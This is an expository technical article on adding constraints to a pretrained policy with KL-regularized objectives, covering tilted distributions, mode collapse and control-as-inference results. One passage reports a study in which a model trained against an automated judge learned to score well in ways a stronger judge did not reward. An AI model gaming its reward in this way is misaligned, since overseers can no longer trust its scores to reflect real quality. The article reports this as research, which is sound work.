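# Adding behavioral constraints to a pretrained policy with KL-regularized control

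## Reference policies, constraints and the KL penalty

KL-regularized control is a family of methods in control theory and reinforcement learning that reward an agent for what it does and penalize it for departing from a policy it already had. Developers of large neural networks use these methods to adjust a network after its main training, for example to add a constraint that the training left out. A company may have a chatbot that writes well but sometimes curses, or a robot arm that stacks boxes reliably but swings too close to people. It wants to stop the cursing or the swinging without changing anything else. KL-regularized control measures how far a new policy departs from the old one, so the company can look for the policy that meets the constraint with the smallest departure.

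### Policies for controllers and language models

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each state. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with a thermostat. The state is the room temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and one simple policy turns the heater on with probability 1 below 70°F and probability 0 otherwise. After each action, the room warms or cools at a rate the thermostat doesn't control.

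A language model is also a policy. A user supplies a prompt, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and a sampler draws one. That token joins the prefix, the part of the response generated so far, and the model computes new probabilities. The state is the prompt and prefix together, and the action is the next token. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) sets the problem up this way for networks that generate melodies note by note. A chosen token determines the next prefix exactly, while rooms and robots respond with some randomness, and this difference from the thermostat matters a good deal for the mathematics.

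The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, so one can also treat the response as a single action taken in answer to the prompt. Lambert describes this as the usual convention for fine-tuning language models on human preferences. The definitions are simplest in this view.

Pretraining adjusts a model's weights until it predicts text well, and a shorter round of supervised training on example answers usually follows. The final weights determine the probability of every possible response to every prompt. These probabilities reflect the model's useful grammar, knowledge and tone, as well as its cursing. They also show how much more likely one acceptable response is than another. The reference policy is this trained policy, frozen and used as the baseline for measuring departures. In language-model work, it is usually the model produced by supervised training,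 as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. Jaques and colleagues treated theirs as a black box, using its probabilities without changing its weights.

### Hard constraints, soft constraints and required averages

A hard constraint is a yes-or-no condition that every output must meet. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) gives the example of a dialogue system that must never produce a curse word but may otherwise behave as before.

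A soft constraint scores each output and favors higher scores, but doesn't rule any output out. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) wanted a model to continue story excerpts in a "positive and happy" way. The model could still produce a gloomy continuation, but it was meant to score lower.

A required average is a soft constraint with an exact target that applies to the whole collection of outputs. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) gives the example of a model whose texts should all be about sports, with half of them mentioning a female character. No single text can meet or break the second condition. The model misses the target if 80% of its texts mention a female character, just as it does if only 20% do.

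Khalifa and colleagues express the sports condition and the fifty-percent condition in the same form. Let φ(y) be 1 if text y has the property in question and 0 if it does not. The fifty-percent condition requires the average of φ over the model's outputs to be 0.5. The sports condition requires an average of 1.0, which is possible only if every text qualifies, since φ never exceeds 1. A hard constraint is therefore the extreme case of a required average. The designer still has to choose between them, and the choice changes the result. For example, "Be polite" could mean a ban on insults, a politeness score to increase, or a cap on the share of curt replies.

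### Reward and divergence

A reward r(x, y) is a number that rates response y to prompt x, with higher numbers for better responses. It can come from a fixed rule, a classifier, or a model trained on human judgments. A soft constraint is already a reward. A hard constraint becomes one if permitted responses get 0 and violations get minus infinity, because any policy that gives a violation positive probability then has an expected reward of minus infinity. To meet a required average for a property, the designer rewards the property and tunes the size of the reward until the average matches the requirement. Khalifa and colleagues tuned this size numerically, using samples from the original model.

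Maximizing reward alone goes wrong. As Korbak and colleagues point out, the policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the single best-scoring response, or spreads it over the few that tie for best. This happens even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly and the search for good responses is flawless. A chatbot that gives everyone the same impeccable sentence has lost most of what pretraining gave it. (With a hard constraint scored as 0 or minus infinity the trouble takes another form: all permitted responses tie, and the reward offers no reason to prefer a fluent one to gibberish.)

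The remedy is to charge for distance from the reference. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures that distance. With π for the new policy and π₀ for the reference, it is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · log [ π(y) / π₀(y) ],

where the sum runs over all responses y. In words, draw responses from the new policy, take the logarithm of how many times likelier each one is under the new policy than under the reference, and average. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

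Suppose a chatbot opens with "Hello" half the time and "Good day" the other half, and a new policy says "Good day" 90% of the time. The KL divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. Swapping the two policies gives 0.51 nats, so KL is not a distance in the strict sense. It is zero when the policies are identical and positive otherwise. The divergence is infinite if the new policy gives any probability to a response that has probability zero under the reference.

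For a language model, the divergence is easy to estimate from samples. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so its log probability is a sum over tokens. One generates many responses from the new policy, scores each token under both models, adds up the differences in log probability for each response, and averages the totals.

### The objective

The KL-regularized objective puts the two quantities together:

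J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), with y drawn from π.

The KL coefficient β sets how much reward the objective subtracts for each nat of divergence from the reference policy. In the greeting example, let "Good day" have reward 1 and "Hello" have reward 0. Raising the probability of "Good day" from 50% to 90% increases the expected reward by 0.4 and the penalty by 0.37β, so the change improves the objective only if β is below about 1.09. A large β keeps the policy near its reference, and a small β lets it move further away to increase reward. Some papers, including *Sequence Tutor*, divide the reward by a constant instead of multiplying the divergence by that constant, which gives the same trade-off. The policy that maximizes the objective has an explicit form, the reference distribution reweighted by the reward.

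Ziegler and colleagues used β = 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. For story continuations, they set a target for the divergence and adjusted β during training, raising it when the divergence was above the target and lowering it when the divergence was below. The target for positive sentiment was 10 nats, which means that a typical response from the new policy was about 22,000 times more likely under that policy than under the reference. Over a continuation of 24 tokens, this is a factor of about 1.5 per token, so small changes at each token can add up to a very different distribution over responses.

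Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's outputs varied, and it keeps them within the range of text where the learned reward is valid. In the story task, it was also part of the task definition, because the human judges rated only style and the penalty was there to keep the text coherent and on topic. This last reason matters most when adding a constraint to a finished policy, because the constraint's score covers only one property and the reference policy has to represent all the others that nobody wrote down.

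The claim that the penalty keeps the policy where the reward is valid has weaker support. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model against an automated judge, with penalty weights from 0 to 0.1. At every weight, the model learned to score well with that judge in ways that a stronger judge did not reward. The penalty limits how far a policy moves from the reference, but it does not correct a reward that favors the wrong behavior.

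### How the penalty entered RLHF

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to score well with the reward model. The KL penalty used in RLHF comes from *Sequence Tutor* (2017), in which a melody network learned rules of music theory while being penalized for diverging from a frozen copy of itself. *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) applied the penalty to chatbots that learn from people's reactions. Ziegler and colleagues brought it from there into RLHF, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) kept it for larger models. RLHF with this penalty became standard with InstructGPT, the instruction-following version of GPT-3 that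 OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

In *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, Lambert reports that developers of reasoning models, which train on answers that a program can check, often drop the KL penalty, and that the published recipes for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 omit it. He attributes this to checkable rewards being much harder to over-optimize than learned ones. That argument does not carry over well to adding a new constraint to an existing policy. For example, a program can check whether a response contains curse words, but a model trained only to avoid them could pass the check with useless responses.

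### Reweighting, retraining and rare behavior

Most of the objective's consequences can be seen in a small example. Suppose a prompt has only four possible responses, and a hard constraint permits two of them.

| Response | Reference probability | Meets the constraint? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | No |
| B | 0.30 | No |
| C | 0.19 | Yes |
| D | 0.01 | Yes |

The reference policy meets the constraint one time in five, but many new policies would meet it every time. One that always answers C has a divergence of 1.66 nats from the reference, one that tosses a fair coin between C and D has 2.44, and one that always answers D has 4.61. All three satisfy the constraint equally well, but their divergences differ sharply. None of them has the lowest divergence possible for a policy that always meets the constraint.

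Developers can do quite different things with a case like this, and the same words, "fine-tuning" or "alignment", often cover all of them.

Practitioners can impose a constraint by reweighting the model's outputs instead of changing its weights. The simplest version is a filter that draws responses from the frozen policy until one satisfies the constraint. If the reward is graded, each response can be weighted according to its reward. Ziegler and colleagues did this to estimate how much reward the best possible policy could earn at a given divergence from their frozen model. Without training a network, they drew a large number of continuations from the model and weighted each by exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the KL coefficient.

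They can also train new weights toward the reweighted distribution, so that the new model samples from it directly, without a filter. Khalifa and colleagues first wrote down the target distribution, which their constraints and the original model completely determine. They then trained a second model to imitate it, because a formula for relative probabilities does not by itself provide a practical way to draw samples. Reinforcement learning on the penalized reward aims at the same kind of target but can fall short of it. After two million training continuations, the policies of Ziegler and colleagues still earned clearly less reward than the estimated optimum, though more training closed most of the gap.

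Training is harder when the designer wants something that the reference almost never does. The designer might need D nearly every time, or D might have a reference probability of one in a billion instead of the table's one in a hundred. The frozen policy will then hardly ever produce an example to reweight, and a model that trains on its own samples will hardly ever produce one to learn from. Ziegler and colleagues met a mild form of this problem. At larger divergences, estimating the optimum took more samples than they could practically draw, although their trained policies continued to earn more reward there. If the reference probability of an output is exactly zero, any policy that gives the output some probability has infinite divergence, so the objective rules it out for every β above zero. This case therefore differs from the others in coverage, which is how much probability the reference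 gives to the wanted outputs.

Reweighting is the least invasive of these operations because it leaves the trained policy intact and a developer can switch it off. A company that wants to add one rule to a working chatbot needs to know when reweighting the frozen policy is enough.

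## The reweighted distribution that the objective defines

For any one prompt, a single policy maximizes the KL-regularized objective, and a short formula gives it:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π₀(y) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

In π*, usually called the tilted distribution, each response has a weight equal to its reference probability times exp(r/β). Dividing each weight by the total, the normalizing constant Z, makes the probabilities add up to one. A response with zero reward has a weight equal to its reference probability, and each additional β of reward multiplies the weight by e, or about 2.7.

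### Deriving the optimum

Ziegler and colleagues mentioned this optimum without deriving it. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, supply a proof of a few lines, which needs no calculus. Taking the logarithm of the formula and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [ π*(y) / π₀(y) ] + β log Z.

Now put this into the objective for an arbitrary policy π. The reward contributes −β log π₀(y), the penalty contributes the same quantity with the opposite sign, and the two cancel. What remains is

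J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second term is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the only maximizer. Any other policy falls short of the maximum by exactly β times its KL divergence from π*.

The objective balances reward against closeness to the reference. By the shortfall identity, it also measures how close the policy is to one target distribution, which the reward, the reference and β determine before training starts. Korbak and colleagues therefore classify KL-regularized reinforcement learning as a kind of distribution matching, in which a developer specifies a target distribution and then fits a policy to it.

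### Strict and partial compliance in a small example

In the earlier example with four possible responses, only C (probability 0.19) and D (0.01) meet the constraint. If the constraint is hard, the factor exp(r/β) is 1 for C and D and 0 for A and B, for any β. Z is then 0.20, the probability that a response sampled from the reference meets the constraint. Dividing by Z gives C a probability of 0.95 and D a probability of 0.05.

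This is the reference distribution conditioned on the constraint. Sampling from the frozen model and discarding outputs that violate the constraint produces exactly this distribution. The reference complies 20% of the time, so the distribution's KL divergence from it is −log 0.20, or 1.61 nats. For any hard constraint, the divergence is the negative log of the reference's compliance rate, so each tenfold drop in that rate adds 2.3 nats.

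A finite reward gives partial compliance. If compliance has reward 1 and a violation has reward 0, reweighting multiplies the odds of compliance by exp(1/β). The reference policy's odds of compliance are 1 to 4. At β = 0.5 the factor is 7.4, which raises compliance from 20% to 65%. At β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000, and compliance exceeds 99.9%.

| Policy | A | B | C | D | Compliance | Divergence (nats) |
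|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 20% | 0 |
| Reward 1, β = 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.03 | 65% | 0.47 |
| Reward 1, β = 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 99.98% | 1.61 |
| Hard constraint | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 100% | 1.61 |

Even at β = 0.1, about one response in 5,500 is a violation, and the violation rate stays above zero for every β > 0. The policies in the last two rows are equivalent for most purposes, but not for a company that has promised its chatbot will never do a certain thing.

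By the shortfall identity, the best attainable value of the objective at β = 0.5 is β log Z, or 0.41. The unmodified reference scores 0.20, its average reward. The filter that always complies scores 1 − 0.5 × 1.61, or about 0.195, slightly worse than the reference. A developer who chose β = 0.5 and expected full compliance has penalized divergence too heavily.

### What the derivation assumes

The proof needs Z to be finite. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that an upper bound on the reward is sufficient. Without an upper bound, the formula can fail. Suppose a model writes a response of n tokens with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and the reward is 1 per token. For any β below about 1.44, the reward factor grows with length faster than the probability shrinks, so Z is infinite and no policy is best, because one that writes longer responses always scores higher. A cap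 on response length removes the problem. Z must also be above zero, which it isn't if the reference never meets a hard constraint.

Another premise is that π can be any distribution over responses. A neural network with a fixed architecture can represent only some distributions, and the tilted distribution π* may not be among them. The shortfall identity still holds for every policy the network can represent, so the best of them is the one with the smallest KL(π ‖ π*), though it may be quite different from π*.

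The reward must also stay fixed as the policy changes. Korbak and colleagues examine this requirement because the penalized reward r − β log(π/π₀) contains the policy. A reward that depends on the policy generally adds an extra term to the gradient. For the KL penalty, this term averages to zero, so the usual reinforcement learning algorithms optimize the objective correctly. Other policy-dependent rewards lack this property. A novelty bonus that shrinks as the policy repeats itself has no fixed tilted distribution, and neither does a reward model that developers retrain halfway through training.

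### Reading the constraint as evidence

Conditioning on a hard constraint is a form of Bayesian inference. Korbak and colleagues, in their paper on the Bayesian view, extend this interpretation to graded rewards. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the tilted distribution is the posterior, which is the reference policy updated on the assumption that its output is good according to the reward.

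For a graded reward, rejection sampling from the pretrained policy produces the tilted distribution exactly. The sampler accepts each response with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest reward, so it always accepts the best-scoring responses. With β = 0.5 in the example, it accepts every C and D and about 13.5% of the A's and B's, and 65% of the accepted responses are compliant. A smaller β makes it reject more of the lower-scoring responses.

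This reading mainly adds a distinction, drawn by Korbak and colleagues, between modeling (choosing the posterior) and inference (producing samples from it). Filtering a frozen model and fine-tuning a new one are two ways of doing inference on the same posterior. When the output is bad, a developer can ask whether the target was wrong or the approximation was poor. The repairs differ, because more training won't fix a wrong target.

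Korbak and colleagues also use the Bayesian reading to argue that the KL term, rather than reward maximization, explains the success of RLHF. Reinforcement learning without the term collapses onto a few outputs. Some methods that minimize a divergence from a target work well without using reinforcement learning, such as that of Khalifa and colleagues. The argument is persuasive about what the optimum is, but less useful for choosing the evidence, because exp(r/β) is a convention for turning scores into probabilities and, as Korbak and colleagues acknowledge, others exist. They also concede that the Bayesian view gives little guidance on settings such as β.

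They list as unexplained the finding that average reward grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence from the reference during RLHF training. Tilted distributions behave this way near the reference, where the gain in reward is about σ√(2·KL), with σ the standard deviation of the reward under the reference. This doesn't explain why a policy still in training should follow a similar curve over a longer range.

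### Requiring an average

A reward that scores one text at a time cannot directly express a required average, such as half of a model's texts mentioning a female character. Korbak and colleagues treat this as a basic limit of reward maximization, and Korbak concludes in his doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), that distribution matching is strictly more general than RLHF.

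The tilted form survives all the same. With φ(y) again 1 for texts with the property and 0 for the rest, look for the policy with the smallest KL(π ‖ π₀) whose average φ is some target m. The standard method for such problems introduces a Lagrange multiplier λ, a price on the property, and minimizes

KL(π ‖ π₀) − λ · ( E[φ(y)] − m ).

For a fixed λ, this is the KL-regularized objective with its sign reversed, with reward λφ and β = 1. Its solution is therefore π₀(y) · exp(λφ(y)) / Z. We then choose λ so that the average of φ under this distribution equals m. This λ is positive if m is above the reference's own average and negative if it is below.

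Suppose the developer in the running example wants 50% compliance. The odds must rise from 1:4 to 1:1, a factor of 4, so λ is log 4, or about 1.39. A and B then have probabilities of 0.31 and 0.19, C has 0.475 and D has 0.025. The divergence is 0.22 nats, compared with 1.61 for full compliance. The multiplier λ is also the rate at which the divergence grows as the required compliance rises. Going from 50% to 51% adds about 0.014 nats, while going from 99% to 100% adds about 0.07, five times as much.

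The solution is an information projection: among all distributions that meet the requirement, it is the one nearest to the reference. Khalifa and colleagues build their method, generation with distributional control, on this result. They use a theorem by which the divergences add up like the squared sides of a right triangle. If π meets the requirement and p is the projection, then

KL(π ‖ π₀) = KL(π ‖ p) + KL(p ‖ π₀).

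Under the hard constraint in the example, any fully compliant policy has a divergence of at least 1.61 nats. The excess over this minimum is 0.05 nats for always answering C, 0.83 for choosing between C and D by coin toss, and 3.00 for always answering D. This excess measures how far each policy shifts probability among the compliant responses, which does not improve compliance.

To find the multipliers for real text, Khalifa and colleagues draw one large batch from the reference model. For a trial λ, they weight each text by exp(λφ) and compute the weighted average of φ, then adjust λ until that average is close to the target. They reuse the batch for every trial λ, since only the weights change. A hard constraint corresponds to an infinite multiplier, and they find that a large finite one approximates it well.

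With several properties, one has to solve for the multipliers together. *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs* (2021) describes a biography model that should write only about scientists, half of them women. Suppose half of the original model's biographies are about women, but only 10% of its scientists are women. If tuned separately, the multiplier for women would be zero. Once the model writes only about scientists, that multiplier has to be log 9, or about 2.2.

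The odds multiplier needed to reach a given compliance rate depends on the reference policy, and so does the β that produces it. Multiplying the odds by 4 raises compliance from 20% to 50%, or from 50% to 80%. Dymetman calculates that 90% compliance needs β = 0.23 for a model that starts at 10%, and 0.45 for one that starts at 50%. He recommends choosing the target compliance rate first, estimating the reference policy's rate from samples, and computing β from the two. The effect of a fixed β also varies across prompts for a single model. At β = 0.5, compliance rises to 65% on a prompt where it starts at 20%, but to only 7% where it starts at 1%.

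### Setting several weights at once

Developers often want to raise several rewards but don't know how to weight them. Khalafi, Hounie and colleagues (2025) replace the weights with thresholds in *Composition and Alignment of Diffusion Models using Constrained Learning*. They look for the distribution with the smallest divergence from a pretrained model π₀, subject to each reward rᵢ averaging at least bᵢ. The solution is again a tilted distribution, π₀(y) · exp(Σ λᵢrᵢ(y)) / Z(λ), with each λᵢ ≥ 0.

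The right weights maximize the dual function, Σ λᵢbᵢ − log Z(λ). Every local maximum of this function is global, and the maximum value equals the smallest possible divergence, provided that some distribution exceeds every threshold. For 50% compliance in the running example, the function is 0.5λ − log(0.8 + 0.2e^λ). It reaches its maximum at λ = log 4, where its value is 0.22, the same divergence as before.

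The dual function also leads to a training procedure. Its slope in each λᵢ is the threshold for reward i minus that reward's current average. One repeatedly trains the model for a while with the current weights, measures the average rewards, and then raises the weight on any reward below its threshold and lowers the weight on any reward above it, stopping at zero.

Khalafi and colleagues tried this on Stable Diffusion, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it in steps. Learned scores for image quality tend to be higher for images with garish colors and harsh contrast, so they combined one such score with penalties on saturation and local contrast. With equal weights, training controlled saturation and contrast, but the quality score fell. With thresholds, the score came close to its required 50% improvement while saturation and contrast stayed within their limits. In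 another experiment, with several aesthetic scores, equal weights produced large gains on the easy ones but not on a harder one. Thresholds brought every score up to its required level, and the model diverged less from the original.

Equal weights are a weak baseline, though. By the theorem, a developer who picked the right fixed weights would have the same target distribution. Duality provides a way to find those weights without a long search, and thresholds that a person can interpret.

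### What happens to rare responses

C was 19 times as likely as D under the reference policy, and it is 19 times as likely in every row of the table. This holds for any tilted distribution, because Z cancels when one divides one probability by another:

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [ π₀(y₁) / π₀(y₂) ] · exp( (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β ).

If the rewards are equal, the last factor is 1. D therefore stays rare among the compliant responses at every β.

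In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (ICLR 2026), GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use this ratio to argue that the target distribution itself causes mode collapse, in which a model settles on one kind of good answer and abandons the others. When rewards are equal, good answers that the reference rarely gives remain rare, and reducing β doesn't help. Small differences in reward can also produce enormous differences in probability. At β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one of two equally likely responses more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

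*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to argue the opposite, that KL regularization prevents mode collapse, because the optimum gives a nonzero probability to every response that the reference can produce. Both statements are true, but a response with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ will almost never be sampled, so it adds no variety in practice.

The remedy that GX-Chen and colleagues propose is to raise the reward of rare good responses by just enough to cancel the reference's preference. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), picks an anchor z, the likeliest response whose reward is above a threshold. Every other response y above the threshold then receives the reward

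r(z) + β · [ log π₀(z) − log π₀(y) ].

In the example, C is the anchor. At β = 0.1, D's reward rises from 1 to 1.29, and the new optimum assigns C and D a probability of almost exactly 50% each.

They tested MARA in several settings:

- **Choosing between two numbers.** They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer with 1 or 2 at random and rewarded either answer equally. With the ordinary objective, all but one run ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the base model already favored. With MARA, many runs gave both answers about equally often.
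- **Creative questions.** They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter chat model and scored it with a reward model that it had not trained on. It reached 1.45 with MARA, against 1.28 and 1.32 for two standard algorithms. The average number of distinct kinds of answer rose from about 3.9 to 4.1, which is within the margin of error, and a measure of diversity in meaning did not improve. A variant with the arguments of the KL penalty swapped did better, at 1.60 and 4.6.
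- **Drug design.** MARA found 4% to 12% more unique high-scoring molecules for the same number of evaluations. In one of the four comparisons, the molecules covered fewer distinct structural families, 59 against 67.

The evidence is strong for the two-number task and modest elsewhere. Someone adding a constraint to a finished policy also has a reason to avoid MARA. An even split between C and D diverges from the reference by 0.83 nats more than conditioning does, and the extra divergence only erases the reference's ranking of C above D. If the reward covers only cursing, D may be rare because it is rude in some other way, or barely grammatical. MARA makes sense when the reward captures most of what makes an answer good, as it does for a math problem with several valid solutions.

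*SAGE* reshapes the reference policy to favor underrepresented lines of reasoning and leaves the reward unchanged. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides each reward by the policy's current probability of the outcome, so that rare successes count for more. Because this reward depends on the policy, the tilted formula no longer describes the policy that training produces.

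### When the policy cannot represent the target

In the two-number task, the tilted distribution would preserve the base model's odds between 1 and 2. Unless those odds were already extreme, runs that dropped one answer altogether went well past that target. Dymetman's analysis of binary rewards, which are 1 for a valid output and 0 otherwise, suggests why.

Every policy that always gives a valid output maximizes the reward, so an algorithm that maximizes only the reward can stop at any of them. Adding the KL penalty leaves only one optimum, the tilted distribution. As β goes to zero, this distribution approaches the reference conditioned on validity, which Dymetman calls the filtered model.

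Dropping β and minimizing KL(π ‖ p), where p is the filtered model, does not work as a training objective. A standard language model gives every response nonzero probability, but p gives invalid responses none, so the divergence is infinite for every policy the network can represent and cannot guide training. The reverse divergence, KL(p ‖ π), is finite, and Khalifa and colleagues trained with it.

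The more serious problem arises when β is small and the network cannot represent the filtered model. With a small β, a slight advantage in validity outweighs any difference in divergence from the reference. A network can easily memorize one valid answer and give it nearly every time, but spreading probability over all valid answers in the right proportions is much harder because it requires the right probabilities at every branching point.

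Dymetman shows the effect in a model small enough to compute exactly. The model generates three-token sequences from a three-token vocabulary, and a sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match. The reference produces valid sequences about 35% of the time. The trained policy conditions only on the previous token, so it has no access to the first token when it generates the last. At β = 0.2, 97% of its probability is on the three sequences that repeat one token three times. At β = 0.1, 97% is on a single sequence. The filtered model gives about half its probability to the six other valid sequences, which the policy rarely produces.

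The same restricted family contains policies much closer to the filtered model, and Dymetman counts this against the standard objective. But the policy in the family that minimizes KL(p ‖ π) is valid only 39% of the time, barely better than the reference, so a developer who needs compliance could reasonably prefer the collapsed policy. This tradeoff between validity and variety comes from restricting the family, and it doesn't arise with the tilted formula because that formula allows any policy.

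This also helps with a dispute over the cause of mode collapse. *Beyond Mode Collapse* attributes it to the direction of the divergence, because minimizing KL(π ‖ π*) penalizes bad outputs heavily and missing good ones only lightly. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the direction makes no difference for a sufficiently flexible policy, since both divergences reach zero at the same target. In Dymetman's example the policy is inflexible, and the direction matters a great deal. Even when he made the policy flexible enough to represent the filtered model exactly, by giving it access to both earlier tokens, it still collapsed when trained from the reference at a very small β. Starting instead from a policy already trained at a moderate β largely avoided the collapse.

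## Control as inference, and what changes when the environment is random

The tilted distribution treats a whole response as one action. A robot acts many times and doesn't fully control what happens after each action. Control theorists derived the same exponential reweighting for this setting years before RLHF. Their results show how to apply it one step at a time and when it stops giving the best policy.

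### Kappen's path integrals

Kappen's 2005 paper *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems* studies a system that moves under its own dynamics, random noise, and a controller's pushes. The cost penalizes bad states and the square of each push. The lowest achievable cost from each state, J, satisfies a nonlinear equation that is impractical to solve in many dimensions. Substituting J = −λ log ψ, a transform Kappen traces to Schrödinger, gives a linear equation for ψ. This works only if the penalty on pushing is low in directions where the noise is strong and high where it is weak, with a single number λ relating the penalty to the noise strength.

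The quantity ψ is the average of exp(−cost/λ) over the paths of the uncontrolled system, where the cost covers only the states visited. One can therefore find the optimal push by simulating many uncontrolled copies of the system from the current state. The optimal push is the average of the initial random kicks that the noise gives these copies, with each path weighted by exp(−cost/λ).

Under Kappen's condition, the control penalty equals λ times the KL divergence between the controlled and uncontrolled path distributions. This is KL-regularized control with the uncontrolled system as the reference and λ in place of β.

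Kappen's test problem also shows how sampling can fail. A particle drifts toward a barrier with two gaps, and most uncontrolled paths hit the barrier. Even with 100,000 simulated paths, the estimated cost was off by as much as 6 for some starting points. When he instead sampled around the most likely successful paths, 100 paths reduced the largest error to about 0.1. *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) describes how roboticists later built learning algorithms and replanning controllers on the method.

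### Todorov's problem and the linear equation

*Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (Todorov, 2006) introduced a version of the continuous problem with discrete states and time steps. In an ordinary decision problem, the controller picks an action, which determines the probabilities of the next state. In Todorov's version, the controller picks those probabilities directly. Without control, the system moves from state s to state s′ with probability p(s′|s), its passive dynamics. The controller can replace p with any u(s′|s) that uses only transitions possible under p, and it is penalized for the KL divergence between the two. *Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) derived the relationship between this problem and the continuous one.

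In terms of rewards, the best achievable total from state s is

V(s) = r(s) + max over u of { Σ u(s′|s) V(s′) − β KL(u ‖ p) }.

This is a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it. The maximization inside it is the single-prompt problem again, with the next state in place of the response and V(s′) in place of the reward. Its maximum is therefore β log Z, which gives

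V(s) = r(s) + β log Σ p(s′|s) exp(V(s′)/β).

Now let z(s) = exp(V(s)/β). Dividing the equation by β and exponentiating both sides leaves

z(s) = exp(r(s)/β) · Σ p(s′|s) z(s′).

V is the soft value and z is the desirability. This equation is linear in z, so linear algebra can solve it, whereas the usual Bellman equation has a maximum over actions at every state. The optimal controller multiplies each passive probability by the desirability of the next state and renormalizes, so u*(s′|s) is proportional to p(s′|s) z(s′).

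Applying the equation repeatedly shows that z(s) is the expected value of exp(future reward/β) when the system follows its passive dynamics, so an engineer can estimate z(s) by observing the unmodified system. Because the equation is linear, one can also add the desirabilities of separate tasks under certain conditions. Todorov used this to prove a theorem about combining controllers.

Suppose a robot wanders along a corridor of four cells, numbered 0 to 3, stepping left or right with equal probability. A person stands in cell 0 and the charger is in cell 3. The robot must reach the charger without ever entering cell 0. The desirability is 0 at the person and 1 at the charger, and the linear equation gives z₁ = ½z₂ and z₂ = ½z₁ + ½. The solution is z₁ = 1/3 and z₂ = 2/3, which are the chances that the wandering robot would reach the charger before the person. From cell 1, the controlled robot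 always steps right. From cell 2, it steps right with probability ½ × 1 / (2/3), or 75%, and otherwise steps left, because the constraint allows this and the original robot often did it.

In the corridor, choosing the next cell is the same as choosing an action. Saxe, Earle and Rosman (2016), in *Hierarchy through Composition with Linearly Solvable Markov Decision Processes*, point out that u can describe either the system's dynamics or a random choice among actions with fixed consequences. A language model fits the second description exactly, because each token leads to one new prefix. If actions only partly determine the next state, there may be no available action that produces the ideal u, and *On Entropy Regularized Path Integral Control for Trajectory Optimization* notes that one generally cannot solve the problem exactly for the control.

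### Optimality variables

Another line of work started from probability models instead of control costs. Ziebart's 2010 work on maximum entropy reinforcement learning assigned a factor exp(r) to every state and action, where r is the reward, to define a probability distribution over trajectories (sequences of states and actions). *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018), a widely used tutorial, presents this model and the control results together under the name control as inference.

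Levine adds a yes-or-no variable O to each time step, called an optimality variable, with

p(O = 1 | s, a) = exp(r(s, a)/β).

Rewards must be zero or negative for this to be a probability, but one can subtract the highest reward from all of them without changing the result. The posterior is then the distribution over trajectories given that O = 1 at every step. The probability of a trajectory under the posterior is proportional to

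p(s₁) · Π π₀(a|s) · p(s′|s, a) · exp(r(s, a)/β),

with the product running over time steps. Levine usually makes the reference policy uniform, which loses no generality because one can add β log π₀(a|s) to the reward.

Rejection sampling also works here, one step at a time. We run the frozen policy and, at every step, continue with probability exp(r/β) and otherwise discard the whole run. A state's desirability is the probability that a run survives from that state onward, and Levine computes it backward from the final step. The posterior's policy is π₀(a|s) times the probability of surviving after action a, divided by the probability of surviving from s.

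When transitions are deterministic, p(s′|s, a) is 1 for the state that follows and 0 for every other state. The posterior can then differ from the reference only in its action probabilities, and it is the same as the policy that maximizes the KL-regularized objective. For text generation, sampling each token from the posterior therefore produces exactly the tilted distribution over whole responses.

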